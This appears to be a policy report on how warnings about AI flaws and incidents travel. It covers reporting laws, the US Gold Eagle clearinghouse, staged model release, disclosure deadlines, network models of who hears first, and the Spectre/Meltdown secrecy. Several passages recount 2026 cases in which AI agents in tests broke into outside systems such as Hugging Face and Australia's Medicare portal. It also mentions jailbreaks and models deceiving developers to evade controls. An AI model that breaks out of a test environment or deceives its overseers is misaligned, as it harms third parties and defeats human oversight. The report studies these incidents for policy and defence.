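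Governments have also tested models together. Nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. For their first joint exercise, the institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights were already public. Each institute could run the model itself, so nobody needed a developer's permission to share results. Testing an unreleased model this way would require the developer to give several governments access.

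METR's Frontier Risk Report came closer to a joint test of models that the public could not yet use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence about whether AI agents could escape the companies' control. METR wrote a private report for each company, and then a public one. The companies could decide which non-public evidence the public report disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the report. All four took part on similar terms, but apparently only METR saw the evidence from all of them.

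## What reaches governments, infrastructure operators and the public, and how soon?

Outside evaluators may need a developer's permission to publish their findings, and a developer can mostly choose whether to warn its competitors. However, California and the EU require developers to report certain serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027.

These laws cover only severe cases. Governments, the public, and the operators of power grids and water systems learn of most other dangers through voluntary channels, such as a US clearinghouse for software flaws, early access to new models, and company announcements. When AI agents broke into real systems in 2026, the news took between a few days and several months to become public.

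### What the law requires

The table shows the main duties as of December 2026. The last row covers critical infrastructure operators that suffer an attack, and the other rows cover AI developers.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Who else sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident", such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable public safety authority | The public, as anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |
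| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Incidents similar to those in California's law | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The public, through the office's annual report |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office | National authorities where appropriate; no general duty to publish |
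| EU code of practice, for companies that signed it | The same, sorted by type of harm | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office | As above |
| US rule on cyber incidents (CIRCIA), likely from early 2027 | A substantial cyber incident at an infrastructure operator | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | The public, as anonymised summaries |

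SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of its four categories require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. An agent that breaks into a company's servers without injuring anyone would probably count only under the fourth category, if at all.

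The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, is broader here because it explicitly includes serious cybersecurity breaches. After the first report, a company that signed the code must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it only has to meet the Act's vaguer deadline. The Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. It is unclear how this exemption applies to a test that should have stayed inside a simulation but reached the live internet.

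None of the three AI laws requires a developer to warn its competitors or the owner of a system that its model has broken into. California's office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but nobody can obtain them through a public-records request. A developer whose model has the same weakness as the one in a report might wait a year to learn that an unnamed company had reported an incident.

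The US rule on cyber incidents could reveal some attacks that developers miss, because it will require victims to report them. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) explains that the rule will apply to most companies in 16 sectors, including energy, healthcare and information technology. But it generally exempts small businesses, and victims may not know that an AI agent attacked them.

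### A clearinghouse for software flaws

AI models have also become good at finding flaws in ordinary software, and the US government has a separate, voluntary channel for flaws found with their help. President Trump ordered it in June 2026, and the White House (2026) announced its launch on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. It does not cover jailbreaks or other flaws in the AI models themselves.

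Suppose a bank uses an AI model to search the software it runs and finds a serious flaw in an open-source program that water utilities also use. Ideally, Gold Eagle would have coordinated who scans what before the search, so that the bank didn't repeat someone else's work. Katie Moussouris, the security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report on Fable, told Cybersecurity Dive that such coordination "only works on the people inside the tent". Researchers outside it will keep scanning whatever they like. She thought it more realistic to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

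The bank then submits its report through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute runs for coordinating vulnerability disclosure. Gold Eagle's software checks whether the flaw is real and whether anyone has already reported it. A report that meets the requirements opens a case in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. The Software Engineering Institute also operates the CERT Coordination Center, which in 2025 warned seven competing AI companies about two jailbreaks.

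The next step is to decide how urgent the flaw is. Jay Gazlay, who oversees vulnerability management at CISA, said in October that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored" and that he needs proof of a flaw's impact before telling anyone to act (MeriTalk's *CISA Official*). A flaw that lets an attacker take over a system connected to the internet matters far more than one in an internal system. If the bank's discovery is urgent, the CERT Coordination Center can privately alert the program's maintainers.

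Those people have to write a patch, and the utilities have to install it. Mayer Brown (2026) describes this division of work between software companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse controls neither step. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle coordinates fixes but doesn't order companies to make them. A team of government and industry engineers can help, which matters most for open-source programs maintained by volunteers.

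When the clearinghouse launched, an official said it was already receiving and validating vulnerabilities, while its administrators were still building a system to distribute them without leaks (The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). In late October, Gazlay said the platform was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases. Neither statement shows how many patches have reached operators through Gold Eagle.

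### Who takes part, and what could go wrong

The government hasn't said who belongs to the clearinghouse. Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* reports that the White House described the participants only as open-source software partners and infrastructure companies and declined to name any. The kind of participant is also uncertain, because Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that developers of open-source AI models are involved. These developers are a different group from the people who maintain open-source software. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part, and an official said the search for flaws would use Anthropic's Mythos model.

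WaterISAC, through which US water and wastewater utilities share security information, has publicly identified itself as a Gold Eagle participant. In *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), it says it will pass relevant findings to its members and invites them to apply to join Gold Eagle directly. A small utility could therefore receive a warning without any tie to the government or an AI company, although it would depend on WaterISAC to notice that the warning was relevant. Because the rest of the membership is secret, outsiders can't tell which other sectors have such an intermediary.

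Experts' most practical concern is staffing. Moussouris said the CERT Coordination Center lacks the funding for enough analysts to run a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could sit for weeks or months before an analyst reads them. If AI screened out 95% of 200,000 reports, 10,000 would remain. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, expects most people to keep reporting flaws directly to the software's makers and to use Gold Eagle only for flaws that need national coordination. That would reduce the analysts' workload, but the clearinghouse would receive only a small share of all flaw reports.

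Lorenc saw more value in what happens after a flaw is confirmed, when the government can tell operators about it and explain what to do. The government knows more than most companies about which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, so it could decide which operators need a warning first. TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan* quotes several security specialists who worry that Gold Eagle could instead send out so many unsorted alerts that operators can't tell which ones matter.

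Collecting reports of unpatched flaws in one place also creates a target. An attacker who got into VINCE's database could learn of weaknesses in many products at once, so the clearinghouse has good reason to limit who sees a flaw before it is patched. But these limits also slow down warnings. A utility could disconnect a vulnerable machine or watch it more closely while waiting for a patch, but only if it knows about the flaw.

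Some of the criticism concerns who is in charge. The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, partly because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, and CISA helps run it. Moussouris objected that the Treasury lacks CISA's relationships with security researchers and its experience of coordinating disclosure. But CISA has lost many staff and frozen some of its partnerships with operators. Before the launch, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quoted an industry source who said the cuts had made it harder to know whom to tell about threats. Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reports that CISA was also missing from public discussion of the new task force in the autumn.

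Banks may hesitate to share the results of their scans. The Treasury has promised to keep those results private and away from regulators, but American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* points out that this promise is hard to reconcile with a clearinghouse that exists to share findings across government. Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, thought the biggest risk was sharing sensitive flaws without knowing who would get access to them. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies had seen little detail about their legal protection.

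Much of that protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulatory action when they share technical information about threats and defences (Mondaq). But Congress had extended the law only to 11 December 2026. In November, 35 business associations urged Congress to keep a provision in the House's defence bill that would extend it to 2035, while the Senate remained deadlocked (MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). The official who briefed reporters in July said that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law.

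### Giving some defenders a head start

Infrastructure operators can also learn of flaws earlier if a developer gives them a powerful model before its general release. Through a coalition called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. TechTarget reports that a month of screening found about 10,000 significant vulnerabilities, some of them unnoticed for decades.

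In a staged release like this one, the partner running the model usually learns of a flaw first, followed by whoever maintains the software. Other users typically find out when a patch appears, and the technical details come later. A utility outside the coalition still benefits from the patch, but it can't prepare in advance as a partner can.

That difference matters because a patch can show attackers where the flaw was. According to Cybersecurity Dive, hackers with AI can now write working attacks for newly discovered vulnerabilities within minutes. A bank that has known about the flaw for a month can install the patch the day it comes out. A small utility may need weeks to test the patch on equipment it can't easily switch off. Staged release therefore helps well-connected operators more than others, although it still makes most users safer than giving attackers the model at the same time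 as defenders.

Trump's order called for a framework under which developers would give the US government advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* describes this access as voluntary and separate from Gold Eagle. The administration has also made the public wait longer, and Gold reports that it asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model. Early access for the government doesn't necessarily give early warning to CISA, the agency that deals with infrastructure. Axios found that CISA had played a secondary role in the response to Mythos.

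Any head start ends when someone else's model finds the same flaw. Anthropic says it sees this more often, so it will publish flaws much sooner after reporting them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) gives the old and new deadlines.

| Step | Reports sent before 2027 | Reports sent from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a high- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days after the report | 30 days |
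| Publish any other flaw | 90 days after the report | 45 days |
| Contact an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days after the report | 15 days |
| Release full technical details | 45 days after the patch | 30 days |
| Act on a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Suppose Anthropic reports a serious flaw to a maintainer on 4 January 2027 and gets no reply. It would aim to contact a coordinator by 19 January and publish the flaw on 3 February. Under the old policy, it would contact the coordinator on 3 February and publish on 4 April. The public would therefore learn of the flaw two months earlier under the new policy, whether or not the maintainer has a fix.

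This makes sense if attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway, but it demands a lot of maintainers. Anthropic already has serious reports that are more than 90 days old and still unpublished, and it is giving those maintainers another 30 days. It will include a patch with its reports where possible and agree on a manageable pace before sending one project a large batch. It will also negotiate longer timelines for critical infrastructure and for flaws in the internet's technical standards.

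The new deadlines don't cover findings that no human has reviewed, including those from Anthropic's free scanner for open-source code. Anthropic hasn't said what deadline applies to these findings. The new deadlines could also pass before the government acts. If a report waits weeks or months for an analyst at the CERT Coordination Center, Anthropic may have published the flaw by the time the analyst opens the case.

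### A pilot for near misses

Some countries now have official channels for reporting software flaws and severe incidents, but these mostly don't cover near misses. On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, joined an online meeting hosted by the Norwegian prime minister and the Finnish president to discuss cooperation on AI safety. According to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, Wong suggested that interested countries start with a pilot programme for securely sharing reports of AI incidents.

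He wanted the reports to include serious failures and near misses "even if no actual harm has occurred". They would come from governments and businesses that use frontier models, as well as from other organisations. He compared this to international aviation, where investigators study near misses to prevent crashes. SB 53 would not cover most such events because it focuses on death, injury and catastrophe. Reports from users could also reveal problems that developers haven't noticed or would prefer not to publicise.

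The meeting followed up a statement on controlling frontier AI, which representatives of 21 countries signed at first and nine more soon afterwards. Among other things, the statement calls for shared reporting of serious safety incidents. The leaders of the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, did not sign. A pilot without those two countries could still collect reports from businesses and agencies that use American and Chinese models, but it would have much more trouble getting information about failures inside the developers' own test systems.

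As with the planned Standards Authority, no one has settled who could read the reports. A trial with a few countries could compare giving the reports only to governments and giving anonymised versions to developers as well.

### How long the 2026 incidents took to come out

Most of the reports these laws require are confidential, so several break-ins by AI agents in 2026 give a better idea of how quickly information travels. The table gives the publicly known dates. A dash means the date is unknown, not that nobody gave notice.

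| System reached | When | Developer aware | Victim aware | Government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September | 10 September | – |
| Hugging Face, by OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | – | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| Three organisations, by Anthropic's models | From April | Late July | – | – | 30 July |
| Outside systems, by Meta's model in Irregular's tests | May | Late July | – | – | – |
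| Outside systems, by Google's model in Irregular's tests | May | Late July | – | – | About seven weeks after the first of the four developers |

According to Constantin, Irregular told Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about the break-ins in late July. The Medicare portal belongs to the Australian government, so the date the government heard is also the date the victim was told.

A delay of this kind includes the time the developer takes to notice what its agents have done and the time it then takes to tell anyone. Better monitoring would help the developer notice sooner, while reporting deadlines or penalties would shorten the time it takes to tell others.

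At Hugging Face, late detection clearly played a part. OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public. Until then, neither company appears to have known who was responsible. Anyone who read Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July could look for signs of a similar attack, but wouldn't have known to ask OpenAI to stop its agents. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their detailed reports on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI made the connection. That delay is easier to excuse, since the outside investigators had a great deal of material to examine.

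The Irregular cases involved both kinds of delay. The developers didn't learn of break-ins that happened in May until late July, seven to 13 weeks later. The published dates don't show whether Irregular was unaware of the problem during that time or knew and delayed telling its clients. Using a contractor adds a step at which a warning can be delayed, and a developer that relies on the contractor's monitoring may be unable to tell whether the contractor found the problem late or reported it late.

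After late July, the companies published at different speeds. Anthropic published its cases on 30 July, at most about ten days after Irregular told it about them, while Google took about seven weeks or more. Google may have needed that time to investigate or to warn the affected organisations privately, so its later announcement doesn't prove that they heard late. But anyone who used the same contractor or a similar test set-up would have benefited from hearing sooner.

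The Medicare case has the longest delay of those known exactly, at 84 days, but the cause of that delay is the least clear. If the developer noticed the incident on 19 June, it kept the information from the Australian government for 83 days. If it noticed on 9 September, it told the government the next day, and the only failure was in detection. Any public account of an incident should include the date the developer first knew, because that date would distinguish a serious failure to warn from a serious failure to monitor.

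Where it is known when the developer became aware, the first known alarm came from outside the company, from either the victim or a contractor. This suggests that late detection was common, but the sample is biased because a developer that immediately notices an agent misbehaving can often stop it before it reaches anyone else's system, and the public may never hear about such a case.

Stricter reporting deadlines would therefore have fixed only part of the problem. The EU code's deadline runs from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, and California's runs from when it discovers the incident. If both had applied to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report it under the EU code and until 4 August in California, but its agents would still have been active for days before either period began. In the Google case, California could have received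 a confidential report by mid-August under a 15-day deadline, weeks before the public heard about the incident. Such a report may exist without the public knowing, because the law does not require anyone to reveal it.

Faster detection depends more on what developers and contractors can see during a test. Gazlay advised operators of critical systems to know what data leaves those systems, and developers could do the same for test environments. If a test is supposed to have no outside connection, any outgoing traffic should raise an alarm while the test is still running, before anyone has to decide whether the law requires a report.

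## Does a core concentrate safety information, and is that harmful?

The dates of the 2026 break-ins show that some organisations heard about them weeks before others. A simple model of how news spreads helps explain when well-connected organisations will hear first. Whether the delay does harm depends on what the news is and what the organisations that heard later could have done with it.

### Who hears, and how soon

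*Gaps in Information Access in Social Networks* (Fish, Bashardoust and colleagues, 2019) defines a node's access as the probability that it receives a piece of information. The paper uses a standard model called the independent cascade, in which some nodes start with the information and each newly informed node gets one chance to tell each of its neighbours in the next round. Each attempt succeeds with the same probability, α. The measure leaves out how long the information takes to arrive. This delay matters for safety information because a warning that arrives after an attack is of little use. Counting the model's rounds gives a rough estimate of the delay.

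In the eight-node example, A, B and C are tied to one another, D and E are tied to A, F and G to B, and H to C. Here α is 0.5. *Fast algorithms to improve fair information access in networks* (2024) notes that the model is equivalent to deleting each tie with probability 1 − α and seeing which nodes the news can still reach, so a small example is easy to work out by hand.

Suppose A discovers a flaw. D and E each hear with probability 0.5. B also hears directly with probability 0.5, and if that fails, it can still hear through C with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25:

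P(B hears) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625

The same goes for C. F and G rely on B, and H relies on C, so each of them hears with probability 0.5 × 0.625, or about 0.31. The average number of others who hear is therefore

2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.625 + 3 × 0.3125 = 3.19

If H discovers the flaw instead, the average is only 1.75. Because these ties work in both directions, the same totals also measure how much each organisation hears. If a randomly chosen other organisation makes a finding, A has a 46% chance of learning of it and H has a 25% chance. H also hears later. If each round takes a week and A's finding reaches both D and H, D always hears after one week and H after 2.2 weeks on average.

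A's advantage over H depends heavily on how often news passes along a tie (α). A's findings reach 3.6 times as many organisations as H's when α is 0.1, 1.8 times as many when it is 0.5, and 1.1 times as many when it is 0.9. Being central therefore matters most where secrecy stops most warnings, as it does among competing companies.

*Reducing Access Disparities in Networks using Edge Augmentation* (2022) describes each node by a list of its chances of hearing from every other node. The lists for D and E are almost identical because both nodes depend on A. The two nodes would tend to miss the same warnings, so neither could rely on the other as a backup.

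The results also depend heavily on what A does. The table gives the average number of other organisations that hear of a finding.

| What A does with findings it makes or hears about | Finding starts at A | Starts at D | Starts at H | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes them on like everyone else | 3.19 | 1.84 | 1.75 | 2.31 |
| Tells nobody | 0 | 0.50 | 1.31 | 1.21 |
| Publishes them in an open bulletin | 7 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 3.92 |
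| Publishes them, as does everyone else | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

When A shares nothing, it still receives 46% of other organisations' findings, but D and E receive none. An evaluator that tests several developers' models under confidentiality agreements is in much the same position as A. A bulletin that only A can write to helps H much less than one that everyone can write to, because H's finding has to reach A first. If everyone can write to and read the bulletin, an organisation's place in the network no longer matters, but attackers can read it too.

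Suppose A can brief one other organisation before the news starts to spread. Briefing F would inform the most organisations on average, 5.25 of the eight. Briefing B would inform 5.13, but it would give H, the organisation least likely to hear, a 38% chance instead of 34%. Fish and colleagues recommend raising the lowest probability. They prove that this goal rules out the worst outcome, in which the gap between two groups widens and the group that started behind gains nothing. Informing as many nodes as possible does not rule it out. But even raising the lowest probability can widen the gap. Briefing B increases the difference between the average chances of hearing in the core (A, B and C) and the periphery from 36 to 44 percentage points, while briefing F reduces it to 28.

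### A dense core may share very little

These results assume that every tie is equally likely to carry news. If A, B and C are competitors, the ties between them may carry much less news than their ties to customers and contractors. With α at 0.1 inside the core and 0.5 elsewhere, A's finding reaches D 50% of the time but B only 11%. The network diagram would look the same, but peripheral organisations would hear more from A than the rest of the core does.

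Studies of network position can easily be mistaken for studies of access to information. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities in the computer science coauthorship network* (Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues, 2026) mapped joint papers among 5,348 computer scientists at US universities. Staff of top-ranked departments were in a densely connected core, and those of low-ranked departments were towards the edge. Barnes and colleagues take a position near the edge to mean worse access to information. That is plausible, but they didn't record who received what, and anyone can read most computer science papers once they are published.

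Publication can also inform the public about an incident before a well-connected developer recognizes its own part in it. The public heard about the Hugging Face attack four days before OpenAI, one of the best-connected developers, linked the attack to its own agents. The overlapping memberships of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI therefore show that these companies could easily keep information among themselves, but not that they do.

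### Reasons to keep the circle small

Secrecy is the most obvious reason to limit who receives safety information. If each of n members has a 1% chance of leaking a jailbreak, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 6% for six members, 18% for 20 and 70% for 120. The 1% is invented, but the risk rises with every recipient, including those who can't do anything useful with the jailbreak. A sender can reduce the danger by leaving out the details needed to reproduce the jailbreak, though even a vague description may help an attacker work out where to look.

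Many recipients also have no use for a given warning, and Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for this. A company that only resells a chatbot can't retrain the underlying model, and if it receives too many irrelevant warnings, its staff may overlook one they could act on. But senders often don't know whom a flaw affects. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable looked like a problem with a single model until Anthropic ran the same tasks on other companies' models.

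Companies that withhold warnings are easier to spot in a small group. Each company would rather receive warnings than send them, because reporting a flaw may harm its reputation while most of the benefit goes to its competitors. If one company in a group of six never sends any, the other five will notice and can stop sending warnings to it, whereas it would hardly stand out in a group of 120. People who deal with each other repeatedly also learn who can keep a secret.

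This is probably the best argument for a small circle, since an exchange helps no one if nobody contributes. It supports restricting who takes part in the first, frank discussion, but not keeping the results from everyone else indefinitely. A small developer that reads a warning takes nothing away from the members. If outsiders received everything immediately, though, members would have less reason to stay and contribute. Giving members the results a few weeks early would preserve some of that incentive.

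*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that competition between leading developers could become a race to the bottom, in which they sacrifice safety for the next product. If only a few companies lead development, an agreement among them might be enough to slow the race. But this argument supports limits on development, which are legally much riskier than sharing warnings, and it holds only while other developers are well behind.

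### What the rest lose

Attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. Suppose ten companies' models share a flaw, and six of the companies fix it after a private warning. An attacker who tries all ten can still exploit the flaw in the other four. If the six have the most capable models, their fixes at least limit what the attacker can do. That is a good reason to warn those companies first, but it doesn't justify leaving out the others, especially when their models are nearly as capable. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable, and its developer, Moonshot, is outside the Frontier Model Forum.

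The core may also miss discoveries made outside it. In the example, A hears of H's finding only 31% of the time. Researchers can contact large developers without being members of any group, and Anthropic pays outsiders for some jailbreaks. But reports help only if someone reads them, and the researcher who emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI received an automated reply.

A network that relies on one hub is fragile. If A closes, D and E lose all contact with the others, and a finding at H reaches only one other organisation on average instead of 1.75. Even a hub that stays open can become a bottleneck if it loses staff or funding. A second hub would provide a backup, but secrets could leak from it too.

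Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, is more concerned about who writes the rules than about who receives warnings. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September 2026, he agrees that AI needs guardrails. But he argues that a few dominant companies, which he calls "a cartel by any other name", want permission to bend competition rules and set the terms for everyone else.

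Gomez compares their plans to the regulation of credit ratings. In 1975, he writes, the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave official status to three rating firms without publishing criteria for other firms to earn it. The three firms took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. The comparison fits outside evaluators better than it fits warnings between developers. Anthropic, for example, is paying Faculty to evaluate it, although METR refuses such payments.

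Two days after the essay, Gomez told an investment summit in Toronto that solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He also said that Amodei's call to loosen antitrust restrictions should raise red flags.

Cohere competes with the companies Gomez criticises, so he has an interest in stopping them from setting its standards, but his objection still has merit. If only a few companies know how their models have failed, others can't check whether the standards those companies propose address the failures or just suit their own products. The Greek outlet Infocom notes that OpenAI's Chris Lehane gave no details of the safety framework his company was developing with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

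The leading companies also have a reasonable defence. They know the most about the most capable models. According to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei's plan called for the US and other democratic governments to help coordinate the companies, so it was not pure self-regulation. But having the best evidence doesn't entitle a company to decide the rules. The companies could give their evidence to a public body, let it set the standards, and keep warning each other.

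### Can more communication make mistakes likelier?

The only danger of wider sharing discussed so far is that the wrong people find out. A 2007 model suggests that sharing can also mislead well-meaning researchers. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman describes four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment, which they understand well, and a new one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but by chance both of their experiments give slight evidence that it is worse.

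If all four see both results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. None of them now thinks the new treatment is better, so they stop testing it and never discover their mistake. If the most confident researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen to about 0.56, so she would have continued testing and might have corrected the error.

Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds. Groups in which each member saw only two neighbours' results settled on the better option more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, but they took much longer. He also tested every possible network of three to six members. For networks of six, success rates were all between about 80% and 90%, while the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand.

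The share of possible ties that existed predicted errors better than any other common network measure, while inequality in the number of ties had no relation to success, so the result is not an argument against cores as such. A ring with one additional member tied to everyone did worse than a plain ring, but a fully connected network did worse still. Turning a core-periphery network into a fully connected one could therefore make this kind of error more likely.

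The effect also depends on narrow conditions. Researchers must be able to learn about the new option only by using it, not by continuing to use the old one. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with other settings. Sparse networks had an advantage only when there were few researchers, each collected little data at a time, and the two options were nearly equal. Otherwise, less communication only slowed learning.

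In Zollman's simulations, the old option succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Telling those rates apart with conventional statistical reliability takes about two million trials, but if the new option worked 60% of the time, about 200 would be enough. Most warnings about AI resemble the easier case. A developer that receives a jailbreak can try it and usually see within minutes whether it works. Zollman's model might apply better to research on subtle questions, such as which of two training methods makes an AI slightly less deceptive. If five laboratories all abandon a method after one disappointing paper, they could be giving up the better option too early, as Zollman's simulated scientists sometimes did. They could avoid this without secrecy if one or two agreed to keep testing the method.

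### Six months of silence about Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown, two families of computer processor flaws, are a good test of sharing safety information with only a small group. Both could expose information that a processor should have kept separate. Intel (2018) wrote to Congress that Project Zero, Google's security research team, had told it and others about the flaws in June 2017. Project Zero normally gives companies 90 days before it publishes, but it extended the deadline to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies working on fixes.

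A core group developed the fixes first. Intel then told some computer makers and cloud providers enough to install them, provided they kept the information confidential. It stayed secret for about six months, until it leaked and Google published on 3 January, six days earlier than planned. By then, significant fixes were in place, and Intel had no indication that attackers had used the flaws. This is evidence in favour of telling only a small group at first. A public announcement in June would have given attackers a long time to develop attacks before anyone had a fix.

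But the circle left out the organisations responsible for warning everyone else. US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, and the CERT Coordination Center learned of the flaws from the public announcement. Of the companies that answered senators' questions, only IBM had contacted the US government beforehand, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*. Intel had reportedly told Chinese customers first (Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018)). Senator John Thune, who chaired the hearing, called the delays and missing notifications "a big mistake" (CyberScoop).

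A House committee had asked whether Intel analysed the risk to sectors such as healthcare and energy. Intel answered that most industrial control systems were probably at low risk because they can't usually run unfamiliar software. It added that telling their operators early would not have produced fixes any sooner and would have made a leak more likely. Intel was reasoning from what such systems are generally like, not from an examination of particular hospitals or power plants. It also considered how fast companies could write fixes, but not how long customers might need to test them. A letter from Thune and Representative Greg Walden, described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018), pointed out that some companies must test patches extensively before applying them, and that late notice can significantly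 increase their risk.

Intel's rule of telling only those who could help was sensible for the technical details but too strict for the news that a large patch was coming. A hospital could have reserved staff and test machines for early January without knowing how either flaw worked. The case also shows that a small circle chosen for technical usefulness may include foreign companies and exclude the public bodies that protect everyone else. An AI developer that consulted only the companies able to fix a shared flaw could easily make the same mistake.

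### Sharing centres for whole industries

Cybersecurity also has a long-running system for spreading warnings beyond a few large companies. Since the late 1990s, US industries such as banking, energy and water have set up information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. A member reports a threat, and the centre can remove the member's name before warning others in the industry. The centre is a hub, but its purpose is to pass information on. One such centre, WaterISAC, has promised to relay Gold Eagle's findings to water utilities.

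Counting a centre's members or alerts is a poor way to judge whether it works. A utility that receives a hundred alerts but has time to read only five may be no safer than one that receives five. A better test would be to compare the date of each alert with the date of the first known attack, and to ask recipients whether they acted on the alert.

Such centres also rely on the 2015 information-sharing law, which Congress has recently renewed only for short periods. Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* notes that the law had already lapsed once, on 30 September 2025. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to hesitate to approve a new sharing arrangement.

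Organising centres by industry creates another gap, because the same AI model may serve banks, hospitals and water companies. Each industry's centre might see only one strange incident and miss the pattern across industries. The Atlantic Council found a similar problem in cloud computing, where each large provider runs its own programme for finding vulnerabilities but no mechanism exists for identifying flaws that several providers share. In July 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz disclosed a flaw in a widely used Nvidia toolkit that affected customers whichever cloud they used. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all in the core of the AI industry's commercial network, so even companies with many ties may fail to combine what they know.

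### Ways to reach more organisations

Proposals for spreading safety information more widely differ in whom they would help and what they could make worse.

| Remedy | Who would hear sooner | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered release | Infrastructure operators and small developers, with fewer details | A partial warning tells attackers where to look |
| Neutral coordinator | Every developer whose model has the flaw | Too many reports, and a database worth attacking |
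| Wider membership of existing groups | The new members | More leaks, and less candour from existing members |
| New ties between core and periphery | The organisation that gains a tie, and its neighbours | The better-connected partner refuses or passes nothing on |

Tiered release would correct the main failure in the Spectre and Meltdown case. For a jailbreak that works on several models, the affected developers would receive the prompts immediately. A coordinator would receive the list of affected companies and the planned dates. Customers such as hospitals would learn that an urgent update is coming, and the public would get the explanation once most developers had a fix. Tiered release is most dangerous when a flaw is easy to rediscover, because a hint may then help an attacker almost as much as the full report. In that case, the stages should be days apart rather than months.

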